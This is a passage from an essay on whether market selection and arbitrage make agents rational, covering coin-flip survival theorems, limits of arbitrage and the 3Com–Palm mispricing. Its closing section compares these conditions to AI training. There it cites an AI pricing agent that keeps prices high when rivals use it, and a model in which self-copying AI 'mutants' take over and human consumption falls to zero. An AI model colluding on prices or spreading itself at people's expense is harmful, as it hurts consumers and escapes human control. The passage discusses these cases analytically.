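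Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model in which selection worked as Friedman had hoped. Blume and Easley explain in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that prices in this model never changed, every firm had the same technology, and firms paid for their growth out of past profits. The profit-maximisers grew fastest and came to dominate. But Nelson and Winter warned that a different rule might become the most profitable when market conditions changed.

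Economists have since worked out the theory of selection most precisely for financial markets, where a trader's wealth takes the place of a firm's size.

### A market in coin flips

In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) use a market with two possible outcomes to explain how selection among traders works. Suppose the outcomes are heads and tails on a fair coin. One kind of ticket pays £1 on heads, and another pays £1 on tails. Ruth knows the coin is fair, but Tom believes it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each has £100 and divides it between the tickets in proportion to their beliefs, as a trader would if her utility were the logarithm of her wealth. Ruth spends £50 on each kind, and Tom spends £60 on heads and £40 on tails.

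Together they have put £110 of their £200 on heads, so a heads ticket costs 55p and a tails ticket 45p. If the coin lands heads, Tom ends up with £109.09 and Ruth with £90.91. If it lands tails, he has £88.89 and she has £111.11.

They continue in the same way. Each head raises the ratio of Tom's wealth to Ruth's by a fifth, and each tail cuts it by a fifth. A head and a tail together multiply the ratio by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so each such pair lowers it by 4 per cent. After 17 heads and 17 tails, Tom has half as much money as Ruth.

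The average loss per flip, measured in logarithms, is the relative entropy of Tom's beliefs from the truth. This is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the true probability of each outcome and b is the trader's belief, it is the sum of p·log(p/b) over all the outcomes. For Tom, that is

0.5·log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204

The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and 0.693 divided by 0.0204 is 34, the number of flips it typically takes to halve the ratio.

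The price of a heads ticket is always the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so it falls from 55p towards the correct price of 50p as Ruth's share of the wealth grows. Blume and Easley point out that the price moves exactly like the estimate of a statistician who starts by giving each trader's belief a probability equal to that trader's share of the wealth, then correctly revises these probabilities after every flip. The price improves because wealth shifts to Ruth, even if neither trader learns anything.

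But selection cannot make the price more accurate than the most accurate trader's beliefs. If a trader who put the chance of heads at 70 per cent replaced Ruth, Tom would be the more accurate of the two and the price would settle at 60p.

Selection can even make a price less accurate. Suppose Tom's only rival believes that the chance of heads is 38 per cent. While they are equally rich, a heads ticket costs 49p, which is nearly right because their errors almost cancel. But Tom's error is slightly smaller, so he eventually owns nearly everything and the price rises to 60p. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this as a general feature of the standard models, in which selecting the most accurate trader removes any benefit from opposite biases.

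### Patience can beat accuracy

Ruth and Tom also have to decide how much of their money to spend and how much to keep for betting. Economists describe this choice with a discount factor, the value a person puts on consumption next period compared with consumption today. In the coin market, a trader with a discount factor of 0.96 keeps 96 per cent of her wealth in the market each period and spends the rest.

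Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy of beliefs from the truth

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, which means that her consumption falls towards zero. If Ruth and Tom are equally patient, her index is higher by 0.0204. But suppose that her discount factor is 0.96 and his is 0.99:

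| Trader | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | −0.0408 | 0 | −0.0408 |
| Tom | −0.0101 | 0.0204 | −0.0305 |

Tom now drives Ruth out, although he is still wrong about the coin. The ratio of her wealth to his falls by half about every 67 flips, and the price of a heads ticket settles at 60p. Ruth would need a discount factor above 0.97 to outlast him.

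If two traders tie for the highest index, the price may never settle. For example, someone who believed the chance of heads was 40 per cent would be exactly as wrong as Tom. If the two were equally patient, each would at times own almost everything, depending on how the coin had landed, and the price would keep swinging between about 40p and 60p.

### The theorems and their conditions

The result for equally patient traders also holds in models much more general than coin flips. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a version of it for a standard model of a stock market. If all traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, then every trader who survives has correct beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a much wider class of economies, in which survival depends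 only on patience and beliefs.

Both results depend on complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event at every date. Such markets give an accurate trader a large advantage. For example, Ruth and Tom might be able to trade claims on every possible sequence of 1,000 coin flips before the first flip. Tom thinks any sequence with 500 heads is only about a billionth as likely as Ruth does, so he will sell her his claims on those sequences for almost nothing and buy claims on sequences with about 600 heads. The coin will almost certainly produce close to 500 heads, leaving Ruth with nearly everything.

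Attitudes to risk do not affect survival in these theorems, but they do in Blume and Easley's earlier model, from 1992, in which all traders save the same fraction of their wealth. A trader who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth ends up with all the wealth in the market. If nobody follows that rule, the trader who ends up with the wealth may not be the one with the most accurate beliefs.

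Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and a correct bet pays double. A cautious trader who knows this might put 60 per cent of her money on heads and the rest on tails, to limit her losses when it lands tails. Another trader wrongly believes the chance of heads is 65 per cent, so he puts 65 per cent of his money on heads and the rest on tails. His wealth typically grows by about 8 per cent a flip and hers by about 6 per cent. Over time he becomes richer than she does, even though her choices are perfectly rational for someone who dislikes risk.

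The theorems also assume that the total amount of goods in the economy stays within fixed limits. Without those limits, the shape of a trader's utility function can affect whether she survives, even in complete markets. Another objection, from Norman, is that the theorems take the economy's path as given, even though people's beliefs may affect it. If enough people expect a slump and stop spending, they may help to cause one, making their pessimism correct.

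### Selection among people who are already coherent

These theorems support the ideal agent less than they first appear to. Tom maximises expected utility as faithfully as Ruth does, and his preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory even though his belief about the coin is false, because the axioms do not forbid false beliefs. The theorems mostly describe a contest among expected utility maximisers, which the more accurate or patient ones win, so they cannot show that selection produces coherence.

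Coherence alone predicts little about market prices. Blume and Easley prove that if all we know about traders is that they maximise expected utility, their markets could produce almost any pattern of prices, because their beliefs could be anything. The predictions come from further assumptions about traders' beliefs or patience.

Scott Condie did study traders who break the axioms. His traders prefer known odds to unknown ones and judge each option by the worst odds they consider possible. Economists have used this attitude, called ambiguity aversion, to explain why many people avoid the stock market. Condie put these traders in complete markets with expected utility maximisers who had correct beliefs. The ambiguity-averse traders either vanished or survived by avoiding risk altogether, and in both cases they had no long-run effect on prices. This result is closer to what Friedman expected,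 though it covers only one kind of departure from the theory.

How much a bettor earns in a market depends on his bets, not on the reasoning behind them. As long as the coin is fair, a man who always splits his money equally between heads and tails because he likes symmetry will do as well as Ruth.

Selection can also remove people who reason well. Suppose two equally patient traders both learn from experience as probability theory recommends, but one considers more complicated explanations and so has more unknown quantities to estimate. Both would eventually reach the truth, but she learns more slowly, and Blume and Easley show that this alone is enough for her rival to drive her out of the market. The winner is the trader who happened to start with the simplest theory that included the truth, though she could not have known in advance which theory that was.

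### When people cannot bet on their disagreements

Blume and Easley's 2006 paper also shows that selection can fail when markets are incomplete. In an example from their later survey, two equally patient people can save only by buying a single asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this. The other believes it will triple his money, so saving looks more worthwhile to him and he saves more. The accurate saver has half of the pair's wealth at first, 16 per cent after four periods, and less than 3 per cent after nine.

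She makes no mistake by her own standards. She correctly expects a lower return than he does, so she would rather consume more now than save as much as he does. But she has no way to profit from his error. In a slightly more complicated version where they can also bet on the asset's return, he loses those bets and eventually vanishes.

Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay found a similar failure in a market with only money and one risky asset. In their example, the trader who disappears is patient and has correct beliefs. Outside finance, people can rarely bet on what they disagree about. A man who overestimates his chance of promotion may work harder and so earn more, and his colleagues can't take his money by betting against him.

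### How long selection takes

Even where selection works, luck can hide its effects for a long time. After 34 flips, Tom typically has half as much as Ruth, but he is ahead if the coin has landed heads at least 19 times, which happens about 30 per cent of the time. After 340 flips, the chance that he is ahead is about 3 per cent.

The speed of selection depends on how often people place bets that test their beliefs. Tom would typically fall to half of Ruth's wealth in about five weeks if he bet every day, but it would take most of a working life if he bet once a year. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied investors who misjudge how fast the economy will grow, and found selection to be excessively slow. He also found that a slight difference in preferences could let a mistaken investor end up wealthier than investors with accurate beliefs.

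Selection works faster on someone who makes many mistaken bets at once. If Tom made the same error about ten separate coins and could bet on every combination of results, he would fall to half of Ruth's wealth in three or four rounds. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, found a similar effect in a model with many assets. An investor whose estimates of the assets' expected returns were wrong by 20 per cent lost almost 95 per cent of his wealth in about 25 years. At a steady rate, he would lose half his wealth roughly every six years. Losses were much smaller in earlier models with a single asset.

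Twenty-five years is still a long time for a forecaster who wants to know next year's prices. Blume and Easley also note that people in slow markets may learn from each other faster than selection can work. Their example is the housing market in Ithaca, New York, where sales are infrequent. A buyer there is more likely to correct her mistakes by talking to neighbours than to lose her money to better-informed buyers.

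The theorems also describe a fixed group of traders who live forever. Real traders retire, and new ones arrive with savings from their jobs and perhaps the same mistakes. In a 1990 model by Bradford De Long and colleagues, each new generation contained a fixed share of mistaken traders, who continued to affect prices. The model assumes they keep arriving, so it cannot show that they would survive by trading. But if beginners keep making the same mistake in real markets, a forecaster has to allow for it even if each of them eventually loses money.

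### Mistaken traders who prosper as a group

The following year, De Long and his colleagues argued that mistaken traders could come to dominate a market without new arrivals. The traders in their model underestimate risk, so they take more of it and earn higher returns on average. Each of them will probably do badly, but a few will be so lucky that the group as a whole grows richer.

An extreme example shows how this could happen. A million traders each have a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a correct bet returns twice the stake. They are all certain that every flip will land heads, so they bet everything each time. After ten flips, only about 6,000 have any money left, but each of them has 1,024 times what she started with, and the group's total wealth has grown about sixfold. A million traders who knew the true odds and put 60 per cent of their money on heads and 40 per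 cent on tails each time would have increased their total by only about half.

Blume and Easley object that this success cannot last. After 40 flips, there is only about one chance in 750 that even one of the million reckless traders still has any money. The group could prosper forever only if it were infinitely large, and Blume and Easley argue that De Long and his colleagues made a mistake by assuming an infinite group first and only then calculating what happens in the long run. They also object that traders in the 1991 model do not affect prices. If mistaken traders came to dominate a market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and accurate traders might profit from them.

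These objections are convincing about the very long run, but anyone comparing the two groups' total wealth during the first ten flips would have thought that recklessness paid. If people took smaller unwise risks, this impression could last much longer.

Traders can also influence prices after losing almost all their wealth. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, show this with a model of a single company that pays out everything at the end. In their numerical example, rational traders correctly expect the company's dividend to grow by 12 per cent a period, while pessimists expect it to shrink by about 1 per cent. A quarter of the way through, the rational traders almost certainly own nearly everything. Yet over a wide range of outcomes, the share price is about five times as volatile as it would be if everyone were rational.

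The pessimists have this influence because they bet on disasters. Money is worth most to people when it is scarce, so even a very small chance of disaster has a large effect on the share price. A pessimist with little wealth can still change the price of protection against disaster, and the share price changes with it.

Milder pessimists have a smaller effect that lasts longer. According to the formulas of Kogan and colleagues, traders who expected growth of about 9 per cent would double the share's volatility for the first two thirds of a very long-lived economy. Irrational traders in this model affect prices even though they lose their money, whereas Friedman had argued that such losses prevent them from affecting prices in the long run.

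### Firms that maximise profit and fail

Among firms, the policy that earns the most for the owners may not be the one that keeps the firm alive. In 1999, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms with uncertain earnings. They defined a profit-maximiser as a firm that pays its owners the largest expected total of dividends, counting later payments for less than earlier ones. Blume and Easley explain that such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest. A run of losses will eventually exhaust that reserve.

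Suppose a firm gains £1 million in six years out of ten, on average, and loses £1 million in the other four. Its owners keep at most £3 million in the business. Three bad years in a row will bankrupt it, and the chance of that in any given three years is 6.4 per cent, so it is certain to fail eventually. If the owners started with £3 million and never took any money out, the firm would have only about a 30 per cent chance of ever failing, but they would get nothing from it. If they instead paid themselves modest dividends and let the reserve grow, the firm would still have a chance of lasting for ever.

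In Dutta and Radner's model, if new firms follow a wide enough variety of policies, nearly all the old firms will be ones that did not maximise profit. Investors may still prefer the maximisers, since a firm that pays large dividends and then fails can be a better investment than one that hoards its cash for a century. An economist who studied the surviving firms would therefore learn how to avoid bankruptcy rather than how to maximise profit.

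Even without uncertainty, changing prices can keep selection from favouring efficient firms. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that when firms finance their growth from their own profits, that growth changes prices, and the new prices change which firms are most profitable. An industry may therefore never reach a stable state, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. The economist Tjalling Koopmans had anticipated this kind of difficulty in 1957. He thought that economists who believed in profit maximisation because of selection should model the selection process itself, since it would lead to maximisation only in certain circumstances.

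Friedman also expected investors to stop funding badly run firms. They would do so at once if markets were complete and every investor had correct beliefs. But investors with mistaken beliefs can keep a bad firm in business until they lose their wealth, which may take decades.

### What happens to badly run firms

Studies of industries suggest that efficiency helps firms to survive, but often less than other advantages do. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied American factories that made nearly identical products, such as ready-mixed concrete, and measured how efficiently each factory turned inputs into goods separately from the prices it charged. Efficient factories were more likely to survive, but so were factories with strong demand, and demand mattered more. A concrete plant near a busy building site can outlast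 a more efficient rival further away.

*Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (Matthew Backus, 2020) examines why concrete plants tend to be more productive where they face more competition. If selection were responsible, competition should make unproductive plants more likely to close or lose business to productive ones. Backus found no evidence of this. Instead, competition seemed to make individual plants more productive, perhaps because their managers worked harder or specialised. Friedman's prediction can therefore be correct even where selection, his explanation for it, is not the cause.

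For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues directly tested whether competition had left Indian textile firms with profitable improvements to make. They gave a randomly chosen group of plants free advice on basic management practices such as tracking stock and recording defects. These plants became more productive than the others, and their owners later opened more plants. Many owners had not known about the improvements or had doubted that they would be profitable.

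Competition had not removed the badly run firms because an owner had only so much time to supervise his factories, which made it hard for a well-run firm to grow. Such a firm could not take over the market even when it made more money, so Winter's requirement that profitable firms grow was not met.

Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2019), found that most large American retail chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although some stores have richer customers or fewer competitors nearby. The chains could make more profit by varying their prices. But since most of their rivals set prices in the same way, none of them is at much of a disadvantage, as Alchian would have expected. Differences in average prices between chains fit the profit-maximising model much better. An economist could use that model to predict which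 chains are expensive, but would often be wrong about how prices differ between stores in the same chain.

Firms in the same market can also differ in how close they come to the ideal. In *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2008), Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller compared electricity companies in Texas. Each company submitted offers stating how much power it would sell at each price, and Hortaçsu and Puller used data on its costs to work out which offers would have maximised its profit. The largest sellers came close to those offers. Smaller sellers raised their asking prices too steeply as the quantity increased, and so missed profitable sales.

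All these companies took part in the same frequent auctions, so lack of practice does not easily explain the difference. Unlike the students in Nairobi, an electricity company can buy expertise when its stakes rise. A large seller gains more from a skilled trading team and can spread the cost over more sales. For a small seller, the extra profit may not cover the salaries. It will then keep making mistakes until good bidding becomes cheaper or a better bidder buys its power stations.

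## Whether arbitrage corrects errors

Arbitrage could correct prices much faster than selection, which works only after mistaken traders have lost their money. A single trader who notices a wrong price, and has enough money, can profit by trading against everyone else until the price is right. Prices could therefore be correct even when most traders are irrational.

Suppose eager bettors in the coin market have pushed the price of a heads ticket up to 60p and a tails ticket to 45p. Ruth can sell one of each for £1.05, and she will owe £1 however the coin lands. She makes 5p without risk, and she can repeat the trade until the two prices add to £1.

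The prices could add up to £1 with heads at 55p and tails at 45p, which would still be wrong for a fair coin. To push heads down to 50p, Ruth has to sell only heads tickets. At 55p she gains 5p a ticket on average, but she loses 45p on each one whenever the coin lands heads, so she needs enough money to survive a run of heads. Riskless arbitrage only makes prices consistent with each other, and making them correct usually involves risk.

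*Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) separates two claims the efficient-market hypothesis makes about prices. One is that prices are right, meaning they reflect what assets are really worth. The other is that prices are hard to beat, meaning investors cannot easily earn unusually high returns. If nobody can bet against an overpriced share, its price can be badly wrong and still offer no way to profit. Neither claim requires most individual traders to be rational.

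### What a rational minority needs

Economists often attribute to Friedman the argument that rational investors set prices. According to Thaler (1999), in *The End of Behavioral Finance*, they have rarely spelled it out carefully. He imagines two assets that are worth the same, although nobody can convert one into the other. Rational investors know this, but "quasi-rational" investors, who try hard and make predictable mistakes, think the first is worth more. For the two prices to be equal, at least five things have to be true:

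- The quasi-rational investors do not control too much of the money.
- Short selling costs nothing. A short seller borrows an asset, sells it and buys it back later to return it, so she profits if the price falls. Without short selling, rational investors can refuse to buy an overpriced asset, but they cannot push its price down once they have sold what they own.
- Only rational investors sell short. Otherwise the quasi-rational ones would short the asset they undervalue.
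- On some future date, everyone will see that the assets are worth the same.
- The rational investors can afford to wait for that date.

In *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, Fehr and Tyran (2005) describe an experiment by Ganguly, Kagel and Moser that shows why short selling matters. Participants traded an asset that paid 500 francs if a company succeeded and 50 if it failed, after hearing a forecast from an analyst who was right 80 per cent of the time. When only 15 per cent of companies succeeded and the analyst predicted success, the asset was worth about 235 francs, but someone who ignored the base rate would have valued it at 410. Most participants made roughly this mistake, nobody could sell short, and prices stayed much closer to 410 than to 235.

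When 85 per cent of companies succeeded and the analyst predicted failure, the same mistake made people value the asset at 140 francs instead of about 314. The few who reasoned correctly could now raise the price by buying, and each had enough cash to buy every unit in the market. This time prices came much closer to the correct value.

Even without such a barrier, one rational trader may not be enough to correct prices. Kluger and Wyatt built a similar market around another probability puzzle, with six traders in each group. Prices were usually close to correct if at least two of the six understood the puzzle, but only a quarter of the groups had that many.

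### When it pays to copy a mistake

Rational traders correct a price when they gain by doing the opposite of what mistaken traders do, but in other situations rational people gain by copying the mistaken ones. For example, if a shop's rivals all keep their prices too high after costs fall, the shop may do best to keep its own price fairly high too. Economists call actions strategic complements when one person doing more gives others a reason to do more, and strategic substitutes when it gives them a reason to do less.

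In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985) and a later article, Haltiwanger and Waldman modelled how the same share of irrational people can have very different effects depending on whether people's actions are substitutes or complements. Rational people offset the others' mistakes when actions are substitutes, but partly imitate those mistakes, and so magnify them, when actions are complements.

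Fehr and Tyran tested this with a game about money illusion, the tendency to confuse an amount of money with what it will buy. Four players acted as firms, each choosing a price from 1 to 30 in every round. A player's earnings depended on her own price and the average of the other three. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds. The average price at equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing her own price, fell from 18 to 6.

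Real earnings were the same in both equilibria. Before the cut, one type of player would charge 27 while the others averaged 15, and earn 600 points, worth 600/15 = 40 in real terms. After the cut, that player would charge 9 while the others averaged 5, and earn 200 points, again worth 40. Groups that saw their possible earnings in real terms adjusted their prices fairly quickly. Groups that saw only the points took much longer, and their incomes were roughly 50 per cent lower while prices adjusted.

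Few players were badly confused themselves. When one person played against three computers that she knew would respond optimally, prices adjusted very quickly, even if she saw only the points. People in the all-human groups had kept their prices high largely because they expected others to do so, which was a sensible response under strategic complements.

Fehr and Tyran (2008) compared complements with substitutes in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*. An earlier version of the paper included a calculation of how quickly prices would adjust in a group of four players. If all four expected the last average price to continue, adjustment would take 12 rounds under either condition. If one of them were fully rational instead, it would take two rounds under substitutes and 11 under complements.

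In the experiment, prices adjusted almost at once under substitutes, and about 70 per cent of players went straight to the new equilibrium. They did better than the calculation assumed, perhaps because mistakes cost them more. Under substitutes, a player's best price is far from everyone else's, so she gains more by working it out than she would under complements, where the best price is close to everyone else's. How rational people are may therefore depend on the situation as well as on their ability.

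Copying can also make an error permanent. In another version of the game, prices could settle at a good equilibrium or at a bad one, which gave more points but lower real earnings. Groups that saw their real earnings quickly reached the good equilibrium, while groups that saw only points drifted to the bad one. A few players tried to lead their groups out of it by charging very low prices, but they lost money and gave up.

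When traders in asset markets expect to resell, their decisions can switch from substitutes, which offset other traders' errors, to complements, which reinforce them. A rational trader has a reason to buy a share they think is overpriced if they expect it to be more overpriced next month. During the South Sea bubble of 1720, Hoare's Bank knew that shares were too expensive but bought them anyway, and it earned more in two years than in the previous twenty.

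Vernon Smith and his colleagues produced bubbles in a laboratory, using an asset that paid dividends for 15 periods and then became worthless. Everyone knew the average dividend, but prices rose far above the asset's value, sometimes above the most it could pay in the remaining periods. Professional traders produced bubbles as readily as students did. The bubbles disappeared once the same group had repeated the experiment three times. In a similar experiment that allowed short selling, the average price came very close to the asset's value.

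### Betting against a growing error

Even a trader who is certain that a price is wrong risks other people's mistakes growing before they shrink. De Long and his colleagues (1990) called this noise-trader risk. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) illustrates it with two contracts for the same German government bonds, one selling for DM240,000 in London and the other for DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys the London contract, sells the Frankfurt one and deposits DM6,500 with the exchanges as security. If both prices move to DM242,500, she gains DM2,500 on each.

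But if the Frankfurt price first climbs to DM250,000, she has to pay the exchange DM5,000 immediately. She will still profit in the end if she can find the money. If she can't, she has to close the trade at a loss, although she was right about the prices.

Most professional arbitrageurs manage other people's money, and their clients seldom understand the trades. When a fund loses money, its clients cannot easily tell whether the manager was incompetent or the mispricing has grown. They may reasonably withdraw their money, even if the trade now offers a higher return than when they invested.

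Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example, restated here in pounds. Suppose a company is worth £100 million, and everyone will know this in two years. Pessimistic traders are willing to hold only £70 million of its shares. Arbitrageurs spend all the £20 million they manage on the rest, so the company is priced at £90 million. A year later, the pessimists will hold only £60 million. If the arbitrageurs still had £20 million, the price would be £80 million. But the falling price has cut the value of their shares to about £17 million, and their clients withdraw £0.6 million, so the arbitrageurs have to sell some shares and the price falls to about £76.4 million.

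A buyer at this price would earn 31 per cent over the next year, compared with 11 per cent for one who bought at £90 million and waited for the price to recover. Yet the arbitrageurs are selling, just when they would most like to buy. Most of the extra fall comes from the loss itself, which nobody replaces, and the price would still have dropped to about £77.1 million without the withdrawals.

Arbitrageurs who fear such losses also correct less of the error from the start. In this example, they keep some of their money in reserve if the chance that pessimism will deepen is above 35 per cent. At 50 per cent, they raise the first price only to £87.4 million.

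Friedman argued that arbitrage could push prices further from their true value only if arbitrageurs lost money on average, which he thought implausible. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, arbitrageurs make money on average and usually improve prices, but they are least effective when prices are furthest from their true value.

Shleifer and Vishny think that large profits won't reliably attract new investors, because outsiders usually lack the knowledge and reputation to trade in an unfamiliar market with other people's money. They accept that new investors can step in, and that some funds stop their clients from withdrawing quickly.

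Their argument fits what happened to Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that had agreed in 1907 to merge their interests in a ratio of 60 to 40. Thaler reports that the companies' relative share prices strayed from this ratio by more than 35 per cent. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had bet that the gap would close. When the fund got into trouble in August 1998, the gap was relatively large, but the fund had to reduce its bet instead of increasing it.

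### 3Com and Palm

The prices of Royal Dutch and Shell did not have to converge by any particular date, but an arbitrage trade involving the technology company 3Com and its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, had a deadline. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

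A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, which implied a price of at least $144.97 for 3Com. Instead, 3Com fell from $104.13 to $81.81. The difference of $63.16 a share meant investors valued the rest of 3Com at minus $22 billion, although it was a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

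In theory, an arbitrageur could sell 1.525 borrowed Palm shares for $144.97, buy one 3Com share for $81.81 and keep the $63.16 difference. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares, she could use hers to repay the lender, and she would still own her 3Com share. Newspapers explained the mispricing the next day, but it lasted about two months. Lamont and Thaler studied 18 similar sales from 1996 to 2000 and found six in which the market clearly valued the parent company at less than its stake in the subsidiary.

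The trade was hard to carry out because short sellers first had to find Palm shares to borrow. 3Com could not lend its 95 per cent, which it had not registered for public sale. Brokers and institutions that controlled much of the remainder had generally agreed not to lend immediately. Individual investors held many of the other shares in accounts poorly suited to lending. Borrowers and lenders also had no central market.

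Short selling therefore grew slowly. Short sellers had sold 19.4 per cent of the publicly traded Palm shares by the first monthly count and 44.9 per cent a month later. The figure reached 147.6 per cent in July, which was possible because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. As short selling increased, the gap between the two companies' prices narrowed and then closed.

Traders could also bet against Palm with options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. On 17 March, a Palm share cost $55.25, but a trader who used options to copy a short sale until November would in effect have sold it for only $39.12. At that price the rest of 3Com had a small positive value, so the apparent free money had almost disappeared. Lamont made some money from the few opportunities that remained, though he and Thaler suspect these opportunities were very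 small.

Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, deny that the prices were irrational. The owner of a publicly traded Palm share could charge short sellers a fee to borrow it, but 3Com could not lend the shares it held. In their simplified example, a traded share costs $100 and will earn $28 in lending fees before the distribution, so a share inside 3Com is worth only $72. Investors also could not be sure that the distribution would happen. In an earlier study of 84 cases in which a parent company seemed to be worth less than its stake in a subsidiary, the prices failed to converge 30 per cent of the time. The timing supports this part of their account, because 3Com's shares rose above the minimum only in May, when the company received tax approval and announced a date for the distribution.

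Lamont and Thaler had already considered lending fees and thought the fees could not be the whole explanation. A short seller who borrows a share sells it to somebody else, so every publicly traded share ultimately belongs to someone who is not lending it. At the peak, these owners held $2.5 billion of Palm shares and earned no fees. Cherkes and colleagues accept that this is a puzzle and suggest these investors may have doubted the distribution would take place.

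That would explain why Palm's buyers did not buy 3Com instead, but not why they ignored options, which offered the same exposure to Palm until November for 23 per cent less, whether or not the distribution took place. Lamont and Thaler's explanation, that many buyers did not know about the options, seems more likely. But under either explanation, arbitrageurs had no easy way to make a large profit.

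### Why wrong prices can be hard to beat

The best evidence for efficient markets is the record of professional fund managers, who are paid to beat them. By the late 1990s, many studies had found that these managers earned less than they would have by holding the whole market. On average, doing well in one year did not predict doing well the next. Thaler, a leading critic of the efficient-market hypothesis, calls this evidence compelling.

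There is much stronger evidence that the market is hard to beat than that its prices are right. Thaler compares prices to the path of a drunk walking through a field, which may be unpredictable even though nobody would call his choice of direction rational. When Thaler surveyed professional investors in the spring of 1999, the median respondent thought that five leading internet companies were worth half their market price. If these investors were right, the shares stayed overpriced because too few people were willing to sell them short.

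Even a pattern that investors know about can be difficult to exploit. Shares that are cheap relative to a company's earnings or assets have tended to outperform expensive ones, although economists disagree about whether this is a pricing error or a reward for risk. Shleifer and Vishny put the chance that a portfolio of cheap shares will beat the American market in a given year at only about 60 per cent. The odds are much better over five years, but a manager who relies on this pattern has about a 40 per cent chance of looking incompetent in her first year, and her clients may withdraw their money before the five years are up.

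Prices are most likely to be right where arbitrageurs can calculate what an asset is worth and collect their profit quickly. Shleifer and Vishny give bonds as an example, because a bond's future payments are almost certain. Shares are harder to value and can stay mispriced for years. Where short selling is difficult, prices are also more likely to be too high than too low.

None of this evidence shows that individual traders are rational. In Ganguly, Kagel and Moser's experiment, most participants neglected base rates throughout 16 periods of trading, even when the market price was nearly correct.

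Palm's price also failed Yudkowsky's test of relative efficiency, because its error was predictable. Anyone who read the newspapers on 3 March 2000 could have predicted that Palm would fall relative to 3Com, even if they could not borrow any Palm shares.

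## Whether AI training supplies the same conditions

Palm's shares stayed overpriced because few traders could make money by correcting the price. An AI model's errors can similarly persist if nothing in its training penalises them. Each of the conditions that economists expect to make people and firms behave more rationally has a partial counterpart in AI development.

| Condition | In markets | In AI development | Where the match is poor |
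|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Badly run firms fail and mistaken traders lose wealth | Gradient descent changes weights, developers drop weaker models, customers choose products | Each stage favours whatever it happens to measure |
| Exploiters | Dealers and arbitrageurs profit from errors | Testers and hostile users find weaknesses, and developers train against them | Weaknesses that nobody reports remain |
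| Stakes | Profit and loss | The score | The score stops when training does |
| Fast feedback | Repeated auctions | Thousands of scored answers to short tasks | Long or rare tasks produce few scores |
| Stable environment | Costs and demand that hold still | A fixed set of training tasks | Users bring different tasks |

### Selection by training, developers and customers

Gradient descent is more like a billiard player's practice than like bankruptcy, because it gradually improves one network instead of replacing it with a rival. Each adjustment only reduces the measured error from the network's current state, so the search is as short-sighted as that of Alchian's grasshopper.

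Developers also choose between whole models. *Understanding Selection Theorems* compares a researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others to a market in which some traders thrive and others go bankrupt. Selection should work better on models than on firms for two reasons. First, Penrose's doubts about the stability of a firm's habits hardly apply to a model, because developers can copy its weights exactly. Second, an AI company can run a million copies of a good model as soon as it has enough computers, whereas the owners of well-run Indian textile firms had too little time to supervise more factories.

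Winter's requirement that conditions stay stable is harder to meet, because developers often replace a model within months and change their methods when they do. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so each has to outdo only a few rivals. Alchian's point that a firm can survive even if it is far from the best possible also applies to them.

Customers may select for something other than good decisions. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a company could sell shops a pricing agent that is good at keeping prices high when rival shops use it too. Shopkeepers would have good reason to buy it. They also describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or more copies of itself. If buyers can't reliably tell ordinary machines from "mutants" that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. This case is extreme,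 but it results from ordinary market selection favouring whatever spreads fastest.

### Pre-training rewards accurate predictions of inconsistent people

Pre-training selects for accuracy in almost exactly the way the coin market did. Its usual measure of error is based on the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that came next. Wrong probabilities therefore raise the average error by their relative entropy from the true ones, the same quantity that determined how quickly Tom's money moved to Ruth.

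Suppose the training text contains thousands of answers to Tversky and Kahneman's question about an imaginary windfall. They found that 72 per cent of people chose the sure option when the question mentioned gains and 36 per cent when it mentioned losses. A network that predicts these percentages incurs no penalty. One that ignores the wording and predicts 54 per cent both times incurs an average penalty of 0.067, more than three times what Tom lost through his error.

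Training will therefore push the network to respond to the wording. If someone then asks the network the question and lets it answer freely, it will tend to reproduce the inconsistency. Its accurate model of people makes its behaviour fit expected utility theory less well.

### What a score can correct

Reinforcement learning can penalise inconsistency, but only if the score depends on it. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, like the victim of the money pump. Its developers show it two items at a time and rate each answer separately. They consider all three items equally good, so they give every answer full marks, and the circular preferences never lower the model's score.

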